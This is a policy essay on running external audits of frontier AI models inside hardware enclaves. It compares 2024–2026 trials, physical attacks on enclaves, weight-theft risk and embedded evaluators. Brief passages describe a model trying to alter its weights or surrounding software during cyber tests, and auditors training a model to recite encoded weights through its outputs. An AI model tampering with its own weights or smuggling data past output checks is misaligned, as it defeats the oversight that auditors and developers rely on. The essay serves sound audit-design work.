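Reviewing a benchmark is fairly easy because the parties know in advance what the result will look like. They can agree on one whole number per category and have the program reject anything else. With fine-tuning and interpretability research, the auditor often doesn't know what to look for until the first results arrive. It may find an odd activation, change the code to study it, and then want an output that the agreement doesn't cover.

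Every change to the code then needs another review. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute in which each party could approve or deny every computation. That works for a short set of questions, but a team that runs hundreds of experiments would spend much of its time waiting. Trask and colleagues found that code review and legal agreements were already the main bottleneck in benchmark audits. They also couldn't make all of Google's code available for inspection, because replacing its proprietary parts would have been too much work.

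The check that Rinberg and colleagues use against hidden messages is less useful after fine-tuning. It tests whether the text is what the model should have produced, and they warn that it does not protect the weights if revealing them is the model's intended behaviour. An auditor who controls the training could teach the model to recite encoded data, and a second run would then produce the same text.

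The developer also can't read everything before it leaves the enclave, because detailed results can reveal the auditor's tests. Nvidia's division of responsibilities puts the owner of the input data in charge of outputs and logs. That makes sense for a bank that rents a model, but in an audit it would leave the auditor to check its own results.

The parties can get around this by running a program inside the enclave that checks the form of each result without showing its contents to the developer. The program could accept only tables of a fixed size, round the numbers, and subtract the size of each result from the auditor's remaining allowance. Rounding a 16-bit activation to four bits removes three quarters of the bits that could hide data, usually with little effect on statistical conclusions. The auditor could then change its analysis within the allowance, and the developer would need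 to review the new code only when the auditor asks for a larger result or a different kind of result.

Such a filter has to keep the auditor's code away from the network and the filter's counter, so the parties should run that code in a separate process with as few permissions as possible. They can also keep an encrypted copy of everything the auditor submits. If the auditor stole the weights, the developer could ask a court or an agreed third party to decrypt the copy, which would include the program used to steal them.

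## Where developers already rely on enclaves, and audits run inside them

Between 2024 and 2026, four projects ran AI evaluations inside enclaves. Only one used a model with secret weights, and that model's developer also owned the machine. Google offers a commercial product that runs a Gemini model on servers at customers' premises. This is the best evidence that a developer will trust an enclave with its weights in somebody else's building.

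### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined ran the first of these evaluations in 2024. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, software that lets one organisation compute on another's data without receiving a copy. The three rented an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud that combined AMD SEV-SNP with an H100. They used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's tests.

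*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the procedure. Each side first provided a mock version of its asset, in the right format but with invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the evaluation code, then submitted it with rules about its inputs, outputs and execution. Both organisations read and approved the code. The enclave then received the real assets, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher who had started the job, and shut down.

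The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everybody on the same call. Moving the assets and running the evaluation took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent about 96% of the time preparing and approving the computation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues treat this as their main finding, and they consider the computing delay an engineering problem that money can solve. But the test put only five questions to GPT-2, so it provides very little evidence of how long a real audit would take to compute. Approval would also take longer for a program that somebody had to read line by line.

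The researcher in the trial could see the model's entire architecture, which the developer would probably want to keep secret. The team also deferred work on side channels. They thought GPUs working together in a larger cluster might leak information through the timing of their messages, and listed this as a problem to research before anyone scaled up the method.

### Gemini in an enclave on Google's own cloud

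In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot evaluation in which each side had secrets to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, though, which is one of the lighter models in Google's range, as its name suggests.

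According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it first, followed by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

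The evaluation ran on a Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and a single H100. The evaluators could send prompts and read the answers, but they had no access to activations and did no fine-tuning. The answers left the enclave encrypted. The pilot is evidence that the procedure works, but it isn't a published safety result, because *Double Blind Evals*, the technical paper on the pilot, doesn't report the model's scores or the number of prompts.

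Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the weights stayed on Google's machines, and the evaluators had no more physical access to the server than any other cloud customer. But the evaluators put their secret prompts on a computer owned by the company they were testing, so the enclave's hardware mainly had to protect those prompts from Google.

The weights still needed protection from the evaluators' code, which ran next to them. Approval of the code and limits on what it could send out provided that protection, and Google would have needed both on an ordinary server too. Google was the party best placed to break the hardware, and would have gained a set of test prompts by doing so.

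The paper's threat model doesn't fit this arrangement well. Trask and colleagues argue that a compute provider would need the chip maker's help, which is most reassuring when the provider has no interest in the audit. In the pilot, the provider was also the developer, the party AVERI wanted to keep away from the prompts. TEE.fail had also shown ten months earlier that an attacker who can open the machine doesn't need the chip maker's help.

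The paper acknowledges that the whole system fails if a chip's secrets leak. But it has only one sentence on physical attacks and discusses none of the published attacks on enclaves.

The evaluators also depended on Google's honesty in the software:

- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.
- Google built the operating system for Confidential Space, its enclave product. The source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody else can reproduce an individual build, because each one takes Google's private signing keys as an input.
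- Part of Google's inference code, which handled the prompts, remained closed to inspection. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

Isaac and colleagues write without qualification that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but that is true only if Google doesn't attack its own system. None of this suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and a company caught doing so would lose far more than the benchmark is worth. The pilot also made cheating harder than a promise not to keep logs would have.

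A later audit could depend less on Google by having Intel check the attestation evidence instead. *Google Cloud expands confidential computing for AI workloads* (2026) reports that Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, is now generally available as an independent verifier for Confidential Space. The inference code would still be closed, and Google would still have possession of the hardware.

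Trask and colleagues also suggest that enclaves could help with tests of dangerous cyber capabilities. They write that if a model tried to alter its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop immediately. An ordinary measurement wouldn't do this, because the chip records it at launch. To stop a misbehaving model, the enclave would need extra software that keeps checking the running program and that the model can't tamper with.

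### What an audit without a GPU costs

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. AWS both runs the machines and supplies the hardware's root of trust, so anyone who uses this design has to trust Amazon, as Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge. They also consider attackers who can take snapshots of memory or roll a machine back to an earlier state, and argue that isolation and memory encryption keep them out. Those protections failed on Intel and AMD servers, though none of the five physical attacks on encrypted memory targeted Nitro.

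Schnabl and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta has published. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and the handling of toxic requests.

Only one combined result leaves the enclave at the end of an audit. The enclave publishes it in a public log with hashes of the model, the audit code and the test data. If the developer later serves the model from another enclave, a user can check that the served model has the same hash as the audited one. The other three projects don't connect the audited model to the one that customers use.

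Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $0.12 on a GPU. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction puts the prototype's cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that is the ratio for the ordinary processor.

Even so, time would be a much bigger obstacle than money. At these prices, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $580 in the enclave and $12 on the GPU, and a developer or an institute could easily pay either. But the enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, so those answers would take one machine 63 days. The GPU, at 202 tokens per second, would need about 14 hours.

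The enclave's limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model's weights to four bits. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. The share of toxic answers hardly differed, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A developer could fairly object that an auditor who tests a compressed model has tested a different product. To answer this, the design has an enclave compress the original model and publish a signed record connecting the two versions. The record proves that the compressed model was made from the original, but the two may still behave differently.

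Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. The enclave cost only 2.2 times as much as using an ordinary processor, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to have an overhead as low as five times, and the overheads later measured on Nvidia hardware were much lower.

### White-box access to a large model

Those measurements come from the prototype by the think tank Pour Demain and the enclave company Tinfoil. The prototype ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs in confidential mode. Even at one byte per parameter, the model's weights would not fit in the memory of eight H100s. GLM-5.1 stood in for a secret model, and no developer provided its own weights.

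Of the four projects, this one came closest to the audit that researchers want. It used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that attaches small pieces of Python code, called hooks, to a running model. The hooks copy out each layer's activations as the layer runs. The prototype also included Pour Demain's controls on what may leave the enclave.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode made this work 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for a model that only answers prompts. They traced the difference to how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Generating one token takes hundreds of operations. Normally, the software records the sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. But a replay doesn't run the Python hooks, so vllm-lens turns recording off, and the processor has to issue every operation separately. Confidential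 mode adds a delay to traffic between the processor and the GPU, and the hooked model incurs that delay far more often.

A breakdown, apparently on a different model, supports this explanation:

| Configuration | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on, no hooks | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
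| Recording off, hooks attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off recording accounts for nearly all the extra slowdown, and the hooks add a few percentage points at most. The absolute times matter more for planning an audit. The hooked model in the enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as the 0.445 seconds the plain model took outside it. Most of the difference comes from the interpretability tool, so an auditor would lose that time on an ordinary server too. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping recording on for every layer without hooks, which nobody had yet tried.

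Tinfoil sells the platform the prototype ran on, so it has an interest in good results. But the figures are consistent with what is known of Nvidia's design. Given these figures, a developer would find it hard to refuse white-box audits in enclaves on the grounds that they are too slow.

The four projects compare as follows:

| Project | Machine | Model | Access | What left the enclave | Secret that depended on the enclave |
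|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 trial | Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP and H100 | GPT-2 | Prompts | Results, to one researcher | None |
| Gemini pilot | Google's cloud, Intel TDX and H100 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Prompts | Encrypted answers | The evaluators' prompts |
| Attestable Audits | Amazon's cloud, Nitro | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Prompts | One score and several hashes | None |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil | Tinfoil's platform, eight H200s | GLM-5.1 | Activations, steering, expert routing, input gradients | Results that passed the controls | None |

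### Gemini on customers' premises

None of these audits put a developer's secret weights on a machine outside the developer's control. Google does this commercially by offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in the customer's building. It serves customers who are not allowed to send their data to an outside data centre. SC Media reported that early users included three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the Gemini release in August 2025.

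The enclave in this arrangement protects Google as well as the customer. Google Cloud promises in its *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* to "protect model weights and prompt data in use" with confidential virtual machines and Intel SGX attestation. Nvidia supplies the GPUs, and Hecht announced in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that the system would include Nvidia's confidential computing. A longer version at IT-Online adds that this technology guards sensitive code in the Gemini models against unauthorised access and leaks.

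In Google's version with internet access, if the attestation service loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until the connection returns, according to Google Cloud. A customer therefore can't unplug the server from the network and study the running model for longer than that. But this connection check wouldn't reveal a passive probe on the memory bus, because the probe changes nothing that the attestation measures. The check also can't work in the air-gapped version that Google sells to customers who allow no outside connection.

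The hosting company Cirrascale offers Gemini on its own premises with protections beyond the enclave. In an account on longform.social, Cirrascale executive Driggers says that the model is held in memory, never on a hard drive, and that the machine turns itself off if it detects an intrusion, which erases the model. This addresses the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from their promises, though Driggers doesn't explain how the machine detects an intruder.

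Google also manages the hardware itself, and most of the physical attacks on memory require administrator rights as well as physical access. A customer who keeps the server in its basement but doesn't administer it has only the physical access. A determined customer might obtain administrator rights, but would have to break into software that Google monitors.

This is evidence that a leading developer accepts the risk. Google must have known of physical attacks when it released the product, since BadRAM was already public. The product's attestation depends on Intel's SGX keys, and TEE.fail extracted keys of this kind two months after the release. In April 2026, NVIDIA was still promoting its work with Google Cloud as a way to keep data from unauthorised parties, "including the infrastructure operators".

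But an audit differs from this product in a few ways. The documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, so Google may not be willing to send its most capable model to someone else's building. Google can also choose its customers, and they pay. Most importantly, customers use the model by sending prompts, and no outsider's code runs beside the weights. We can therefore learn a lot from the product about trust in the hardware, but almost nothing about the danger of letting an auditor take results out of white-box work.

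Other developers have gone less far, at least in public. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs (now Irregular) describes principles and risks for confidential inference, not a working service. Pattern Labs calls confidential computing an "emerging security mechanism" for model weights. Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs in enclaves, but Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains it mainly as protection for data that would otherwise be unencrypted in memory.

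An older demonstration shows how a developer could keep some control over a model after delivering it. In Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the owner uploads the model to an SGX enclave that the borrower hosts. Before each use, the enclave checks with the owner's server, which can limit the number of queries or switch the model off. The demonstration used COVIDNet, a small medical model, and SGX alone cannot use a protected GPU.

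### What nobody has demonstrated

No published case shows an outside auditor fine-tuning a leading developer's secret model in an enclave. *Attestable Audits* mentions only that its preparation step could accommodate fine-tuning. In announcing Gemini for customers' premises, Nvidia says that the data customers use for fine-tuning stays secure, but a customer would be adapting the model to its own documents, while an auditor would be looking for abilities that safety training has suppressed. The auditor would want to train the model many times, in ways that the developer might find alarming.

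None of these projects gave auditors white-box access to a secret model either. The only project that read activations used a stand-in model, and the only one with a secret model allowed only prompts and answers. Access is also limited in audits generally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited", and even access through prompts depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that outside evaluators often get little time and little information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

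*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the secure auditing infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible. Part of the reason is hardware. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's AI chips, TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing. Anthropic runs its models on TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as on Nvidia's. A developer that normally serves a model on chips without enclaves would have to get the model running on Nvidia hardware, as Google did with Flash-Lite, and then convince the auditor that it behaves the same there.

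Audits inside enclaves have also not been tested on larger clusters. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one GPU and GLM-5.1 on eight, the limit for one confidential virtual machine. Trask and colleagues name larger clusters as their next milestone, so the timing leaks that worried the 2024 team have not yet been measured in an audit.

The published accounts of the four projects also don't describe any attempt to break in, such as hiring a team to act as a dishonest host, put a probe in the server or smuggle weights out through the scores.

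## Do the attacks justify refusing enclave-based audits?

A developer has no attempted break-in to learn from, so it has to judge the security of an enclave audit from the attacks researchers have published. It may also have commercial reasons to refuse an audit, such as fear of an embarrassing result, but the attacks are irrelevant to those reasons.

Developers already limit outside access on security grounds. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence institute RUSI, drew on the views of 39 experts, some of them from frontier AI companies. They describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators lack the information they need. They name no developer that has refused an audit because of attacks on enclaves. The argument below is therefore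 a reconstruction of the best case that such a developer could make:

1. Theft of the weights would be grave and irreversible.
2. Whoever holds the machine can break today's enclaves at a cost it can afford.
3. An enclave audit puts a party that the developer can't trust in that position.
4. The added risk is large compared with what the developer already accepts from employees, cloud companies and customers.
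5. No safeguard, and no other form of access, lowers the risk enough.

If all five are true, the developer can reasonably refuse. A simple calculation shows how they fit together. Suppose the audit is worth V, a theft would cost L, and the audit raises the probability of a theft by Δp. The audit is worth its risk if

V > Δp × L

Premise 1 is about L, and premises 2 and 3 are about Δp. If a theft would cost $10 billion and the audit raises the chance of theft by 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 million. Both V and L should include effects on the public, because a stolen model or an unaudited dangerous one can hurt people outside the company. Nobody has measured Δp for an enclave audit, so the argument depends mostly on who could attack the machine and whether the audit gives them the chance.

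### The harm from a theft

Hurel and colleagues recount how Meta gave LLaMA to approved external researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network from which nobody can recall a file.

Whoever has the weights can also train the model to ignore its safeguards. WormGPT, a tool for criminals, launched in 2023. Its creator claimed to have made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with public weights, on data about malware. Someone who stole the weights of a stronger model could fine-tune it in the same way.

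A leak isn't grave for every model, though. Meta, for example, later chose to publish the weights of Llama 3.1. Premise 1 is sound for a developer's most capable models, especially any that could help someone build a weapon, but much weaker for a small or old model whose abilities are available elsewhere.

The LLaMA leak is poor evidence against enclaves, however, because Meta gave the researchers the model files. An enclave audit is designed to avoid giving auditors those files.

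### What the attacks allow, and for whom

On Intel and AMD servers, a host that controls both the hardware and the system software can do what premise 2 claims. TEE.fail demonstrated this with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

A dishonest host would be working on its own servers with nobody to stop it, as the researchers were in their laboratory. The laboratory setting is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the attacks.

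A better objection is that stealing an attestation key isn't the same as stealing a model, because the developer's key server can refuse quotes from chips it doesn't recognise. But this doesn't stop the host of the audit, which holds the recognised machine and can extract its key. So premise 2 still holds for the host, but not for someone who lacks physical access or administrator rights and has no partner to supply what is missing.

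RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* offers a way to decide which attackers a developer should worry about. It defines five security levels. A developer reaches a level if it can probably withstand the following attackers:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: skilled professionals looking for an easy opportunity.
- Level 3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Level 4: the ordinary operations of the most capable state agencies.
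- Level 5: the operations to which those agencies give top priority.

The physical attacks matter mainly from level 3 upwards. An amateur could afford TEE.fail's equipment but normally couldn't get near the server, and anyone with permission to open the server is an insider.

At levels 4 and 5, the attacker may be able to recruit or compel the host. Gloria Z considers an extreme case, a treaty under which states use enclaves to verify each other's AI work. In that case, the adversary may own the machines, have had access to the data centre in advance, and have influence over the chip maker. Gloria Z calls enclaves "unacceptably vulnerable" under those conditions and regards extracting keys with a probe on the memory bus as one of the easier attacks. In more ordinary settings, Gloria Z notes, security cameras and locked cages help deter a dishonest employee.

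Gloria Z still doesn't recommend giving up on enclaves, even for a treaty, and sees the attacks as numerous but fixable. Gloria Z proposes remedies including years of adversarial testing, designs that give up some speed for security, and chips whose designs outsiders can inspect. This is a reasonable position on where to invest, but it does little to reassure a developer that has to decide about an audit on the servers it can get now.

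TEE.fail's criticism is narrower than premise 2 might suggest, since it concerns customers who use enclaves in data centres whose operators they don't trust. The paper gives developers a reason to choose the operator carefully, but it justifies refusing an audit only if no acceptable operator exists.

### Who holds the machine

Whether premise 3 holds depends on where the audit runs. The table compares three locations and three attackers. The remote auditor works over a network and never sees the server. The insider is employed by the audit's host, can open the server, and has administrator rights or works with someone who does. The state can infiltrate the host or force it to cooperate.

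| Audit runs at | Remote auditor | Insider with physical access | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's site | Physical attacks give it nothing. It has only software flaws and the permitted results. | The developer's own employee, who was a threat to the weights before the audit. The auditor's tests and results are newly at risk. | Has to get into the developer's systems, as before. Could also have the results faked. |
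| Third-party cloud | The same as at the developer's site. | A cloud employee could steal an attestation key and then the weights. This is a new risk if the model wasn't already in that cloud. | Could compel the cloud company. This is a new risk if the model wasn't already within that state's reach. |
| Auditor's site | Could ask a colleague at the site for help. | The auditor's employee could steal the weights. This is a new risk. | Could target the auditor, which may be less well protected than the developer. |

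The remote auditor column is based on the assumption that the developer's key server releases the key only to the audit machine, so a quote forged with another server's attestation key would fail. A developer can arrange this fairly easily at its own site, because it knows which machine it set up and can connect the key server only to that machine.

Physical attacks don't justify a developer's refusal when the audit runs on the developer's own machines. They are a greater risk to the auditor, because the developer holds the hardware and could use them to read the auditor's secret tests or sign an attestation quote for a model that isn't running.

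Bucknall and colleagues argue that a developer might want to swap the model, showing the auditor one version and selling another, because the version most useful to customers may do worse in an outside evaluation. They compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as the vehicle's speed and the position of the steering wheel. When the software detected no test, it made the emissions controls less effective. Volkswagen needed software to detect tests because other people had the cars, whereas an AI developer usually knows when an evaluation is taking place and controls the system throughout.

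A forged quote would hide such a swap from the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author works at AVERI, grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, and TEE.fail shows one of the obstacles, which is that even a valid quote can't rule out deception when the developer has physical possession of the hardware.

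The auditor may still be better off with the enclave than without it. Prompts sent through an API can end up in the developer's ordinary logs without anyone intending to collect them. Someone who wanted to read the same prompts in a well-built enclave would have to deliberately attack the company's own server, and would probably need help from colleagues who might report it. Whether that is enough protection depends on how easily the tests can be replaced. An auditor can write new questions after a leak, but it can't easily replace a collection of classified cyberattack methods.

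In a third-party cloud, premise 3 is only partly true. A cloud employee with the right access could attack the enclave and steal the weights. But if the developer already serves the model from ordinary servers in the same cloud, that employee could steal the weights more easily from those, because the host's software can read an ordinary server's memory directly, without a probe or a forged quote. The copy in the audit enclave would then be better protected than the copies on the ordinary servers.

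The same reasoning applies to governments. A government that can compel the cloud company could already do so before the audit. But an audit in a different country may expose the weights to a government that previously had no power over them.

Premise 3 is fully true only at the auditor's site, where the audit gives the auditor's staff, and anyone who can bribe or threaten them, physical control of a machine that will hold the weights.

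### The risk that developers already bear

Premise 4 compares the audit with the dangers a developer lives with every day. Attackers tend to choose the easiest route, so a model is roughly as secure as the least secure place that holds its weights. If those places have RAND levels s₁ to sₙ, the model's own level is

s = min(s₁, s₂, ..., sₙ)

Suppose a developer keeps the weights at its own site and in a cloud, both at level 3. The model's security drops to level 2 if the developer sends the weights to an auditor at level 2, but stays at level 3 if the audit takes place in the same cloud. The formula is a simplification, because each additional place also gives attackers another chance to steal the weights, but it shows why the auditor's security matters.

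The size of the audit relative to the developer's normal operations also matters. A developer that runs a model on 10,000 servers for a year accumulates 3.65 million server-days. An audit on two servers for two weeks adds 28, or about one for every 130,000. This comparison is fair if the audit uses the same data centre and staff as the developer's normal business. Otherwise it can understate the audit's risk, because it counts well-guarded and badly guarded machines alike, and a single server run by a dishonest host could be more dangerous than thousands that the developer's own staff look after.

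The known cases of loss and misuse did not involve attacks on enclaves. Hurel and colleagues describe a former Google employee whom the US government charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres, and OpenAI's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used mass queries to copy its models' behaviour. They also describe attackers who stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier and used them to take data from the supplier's customers. Few valuable models have run in enclaves, so these cases aren't strong evidence that enclaves are safe, but attackers have little reason to build an interposer if they can steal a password instead.

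The same report rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. It rates access to the computing infrastructure as a medium contributor to model theft, and gives side channels as the example. Medium means that the access makes theft meaningfully easier but isn't the main mechanism. Permission to read a model's weights and internal values is rated high for theft. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they don't measure the physical attacks. They suggest that a developer should worry more about what it lets an auditor read than about side channels in the hardware.

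Developers also take risks when they trust outsiders in other ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that some outside organisations test its models before release with reduced safeguards against cyber misuse. After incidents in these third-party environments, the company asked the testers to commit to best practices. Using such a model is less dangerous than having its weights, because the developer can withdraw access. Still, Anthropic responded to actual incidents by asking for better precautions, while enclave attacks during AI audits remain hypothetical.

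A state could also break into the developer's own site. Anthropic reports that its initial discussions left it sceptical that isolated networks are feasible within the next one to two years. An isolated network has no connection through which an outsider could break in. Until a developer's main systems are on such a network, an attacker at level 4 or 5 may find it easier to break into those systems than to tamper with an audit server.

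The comparison is least favourable to pre-release audits. No customer's server holds the model yet, and the weights may exist only on the developer's own cluster. Evaluators also often want a version without safeguards to measure the model's capabilities, and a thief who stole that version wouldn't have to remove the safeguards. Running the audit on the developer's cluster doesn't add a new place to attack, but premise 4 is at its strongest if the audit runs at the auditor's site.

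But a risk isn't acceptable just because it is small compared with the risks a developer already runs. Suppose the chance of a theft this year is already 2% and an audit raises it to 2.01%. If a theft would cost $10 billion, the audit adds $1 million to the expected loss. The developer has to weigh that $1 million against the value of the audit.

The comparison can test whether the developer is consistent. Google places Gemini in enclaves on customers' premises and accepts the risk because customers pay for it. A developer that does this can't call a similar risk intolerable when an auditor asks for the same arrangement with the same model. It could say that the sale is worth more to it than the audit, but that would be a commercial reason for refusing.

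### Other ways to give access

Premise 5 is the weakest of the five, because an enclave on somebody else's machine is only one way to run an audit. Charnock and colleagues think outside evaluators are unlikely to leak a developer's secrets, and that existing methods can probably reduce the risk further. The simplest method is an API that offers some white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For example, the auditor can receive selected activations without getting a copy of the model.

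For more sensitive material, Charnock and colleagues borrow precautions from other industries. The company can screen visitors, have an employee escort them, and provide a room for reading documents. It can record everything they do and give them accounts that expire automatically and include only what their work requires. Contracts can cover the remaining risks. These methods take staff time, which the paper lists as the second main obstacle to wider access, after security.

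The paper also casts doubt on whether enclaves are ready for routine use, saying they need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate. The prototype by Pour Demain and Tinfoil has since weakened the objection about efficiency, but the difficulty of operating enclaves is still a problem for an auditor with little time. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which leaves few days for approving code.

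*Frontier AI Auditing* also favours deep access with strict controls. It proposes showing the most sensitive information to only a few members of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. It points out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers, and the security testers they hire to break into their systems. A company that shares its source code with a potential buyer would have to explain why it can't agree to similar terms with a safety auditor.

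These alternatives protect the developer better than they protect the auditor. Bucknall and colleagues observe that proposals for deeper access usually keep the weights on the developer's servers, where the developer can watch the audit and may be able to interfere with it. They suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what that side needs to know. This would remove the need to trust an enclave to withstand its host, but both sides would have to agree on an intermediary, and the developer would lose some control. The intermediary would also need security as good as the developer's, or the weights would be easier to steal from it than from the developer.

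The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues lists enclaves as a technical control against model theft and accidental exposure, alongside environments from which nobody can export data, session logs, security screening and rules about destroying data afterwards. It makes the developer responsible for the technical controls against theft, and concludes that outside access needs protection suited to each risk, "not a blanket restriction". Google supported the project, and the report doesn't discuss physical attacks on enclaves, such as TEE.fail. Layered controls are still a sensible response to TEE.fail, because a developer that adds them no longer relies on the enclave alone. RAND similarly lists Intel TDX and AMD SEV among the ready-made products for protecting data in use, in a guide that also covers other precautions.

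A developer that rejects every form of access may also break commitments it has made. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to a model's internal parts and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that governments require frontier developers to use external evaluators. Under such a rule, a developer could still object to an enclave at the auditor's site, but it would have to offer another form of access.

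### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised an alternative that needs no enclave. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. On October 15, Anthropic announced the first such team, six employees of the AI evaluation non-profit METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space, and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

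Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture from evaluators. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other firms, though it says it generally tries to share such details after internal approval when there is good reason. It has also separated the team from other METR researchers who work with Anthropic on different projects.

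METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). In earlier negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets, according to an agency report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

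This arrangement is good evidence against premise 5. A leading developer has found a form of deep access that it considers safe enough and that doesn't depend on Intel, AMD or Nvidia. An evaluator with a desk, a company laptop and internal tools is an insider, whom RAND places at level 3, and has far more opportunity to steal something than a remote auditor whose code runs in an enclave on the developer's site. A developer that accepts the insider but refuses the remote auditor can't consistently give attacks on enclaves as its reason. It could reply that it can watch the people in its offices, whereas an enclave hides the auditor's work, but that is an objection to secrecy and would apply even if the hardware were secure.

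Embedded evaluators can also learn things an enclave would not reveal. They can ask staff how the company trained a model, look into an incident, and check whether the model it sells is the one it tested. A developer would also find it harder to deceive six people working in its offices for months than to deceive one remote auditor with a forged attestation quote.

But the evaluators' independence depends partly on the company. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners that banking regulators station inside large banks. Regulators choose those examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts in NDTV's report raise as a concern. Anthropic reduces the problem by requiring its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, but it still chooses them.

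The arrangement is also hard to extend to many auditors. METR is the only organisation with this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A university group or a foreign safety institute may not be able to send staff to a developer's offices for months, and the developer may not want them there.

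Auditing at the company's office also doesn't protect the auditor's secrets. An institute that types its tests into the developer's laptop has to trust the developer not to keep them. If the tests contain classified methods for a cyberattack, the institute may not be allowed to enter them on that laptop, and it would still need a machine that the developer can't look into.

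## Hardening that would change the judgement

Today's enclaves do not fully protect a developer's weights at the auditor's site, or an auditor's classified tests at the developer's site, from somebody who can open the machine. The two parties can add some defences now, using guards, lists and software, but others need new chips or new standards.

### A site that both parties can inspect

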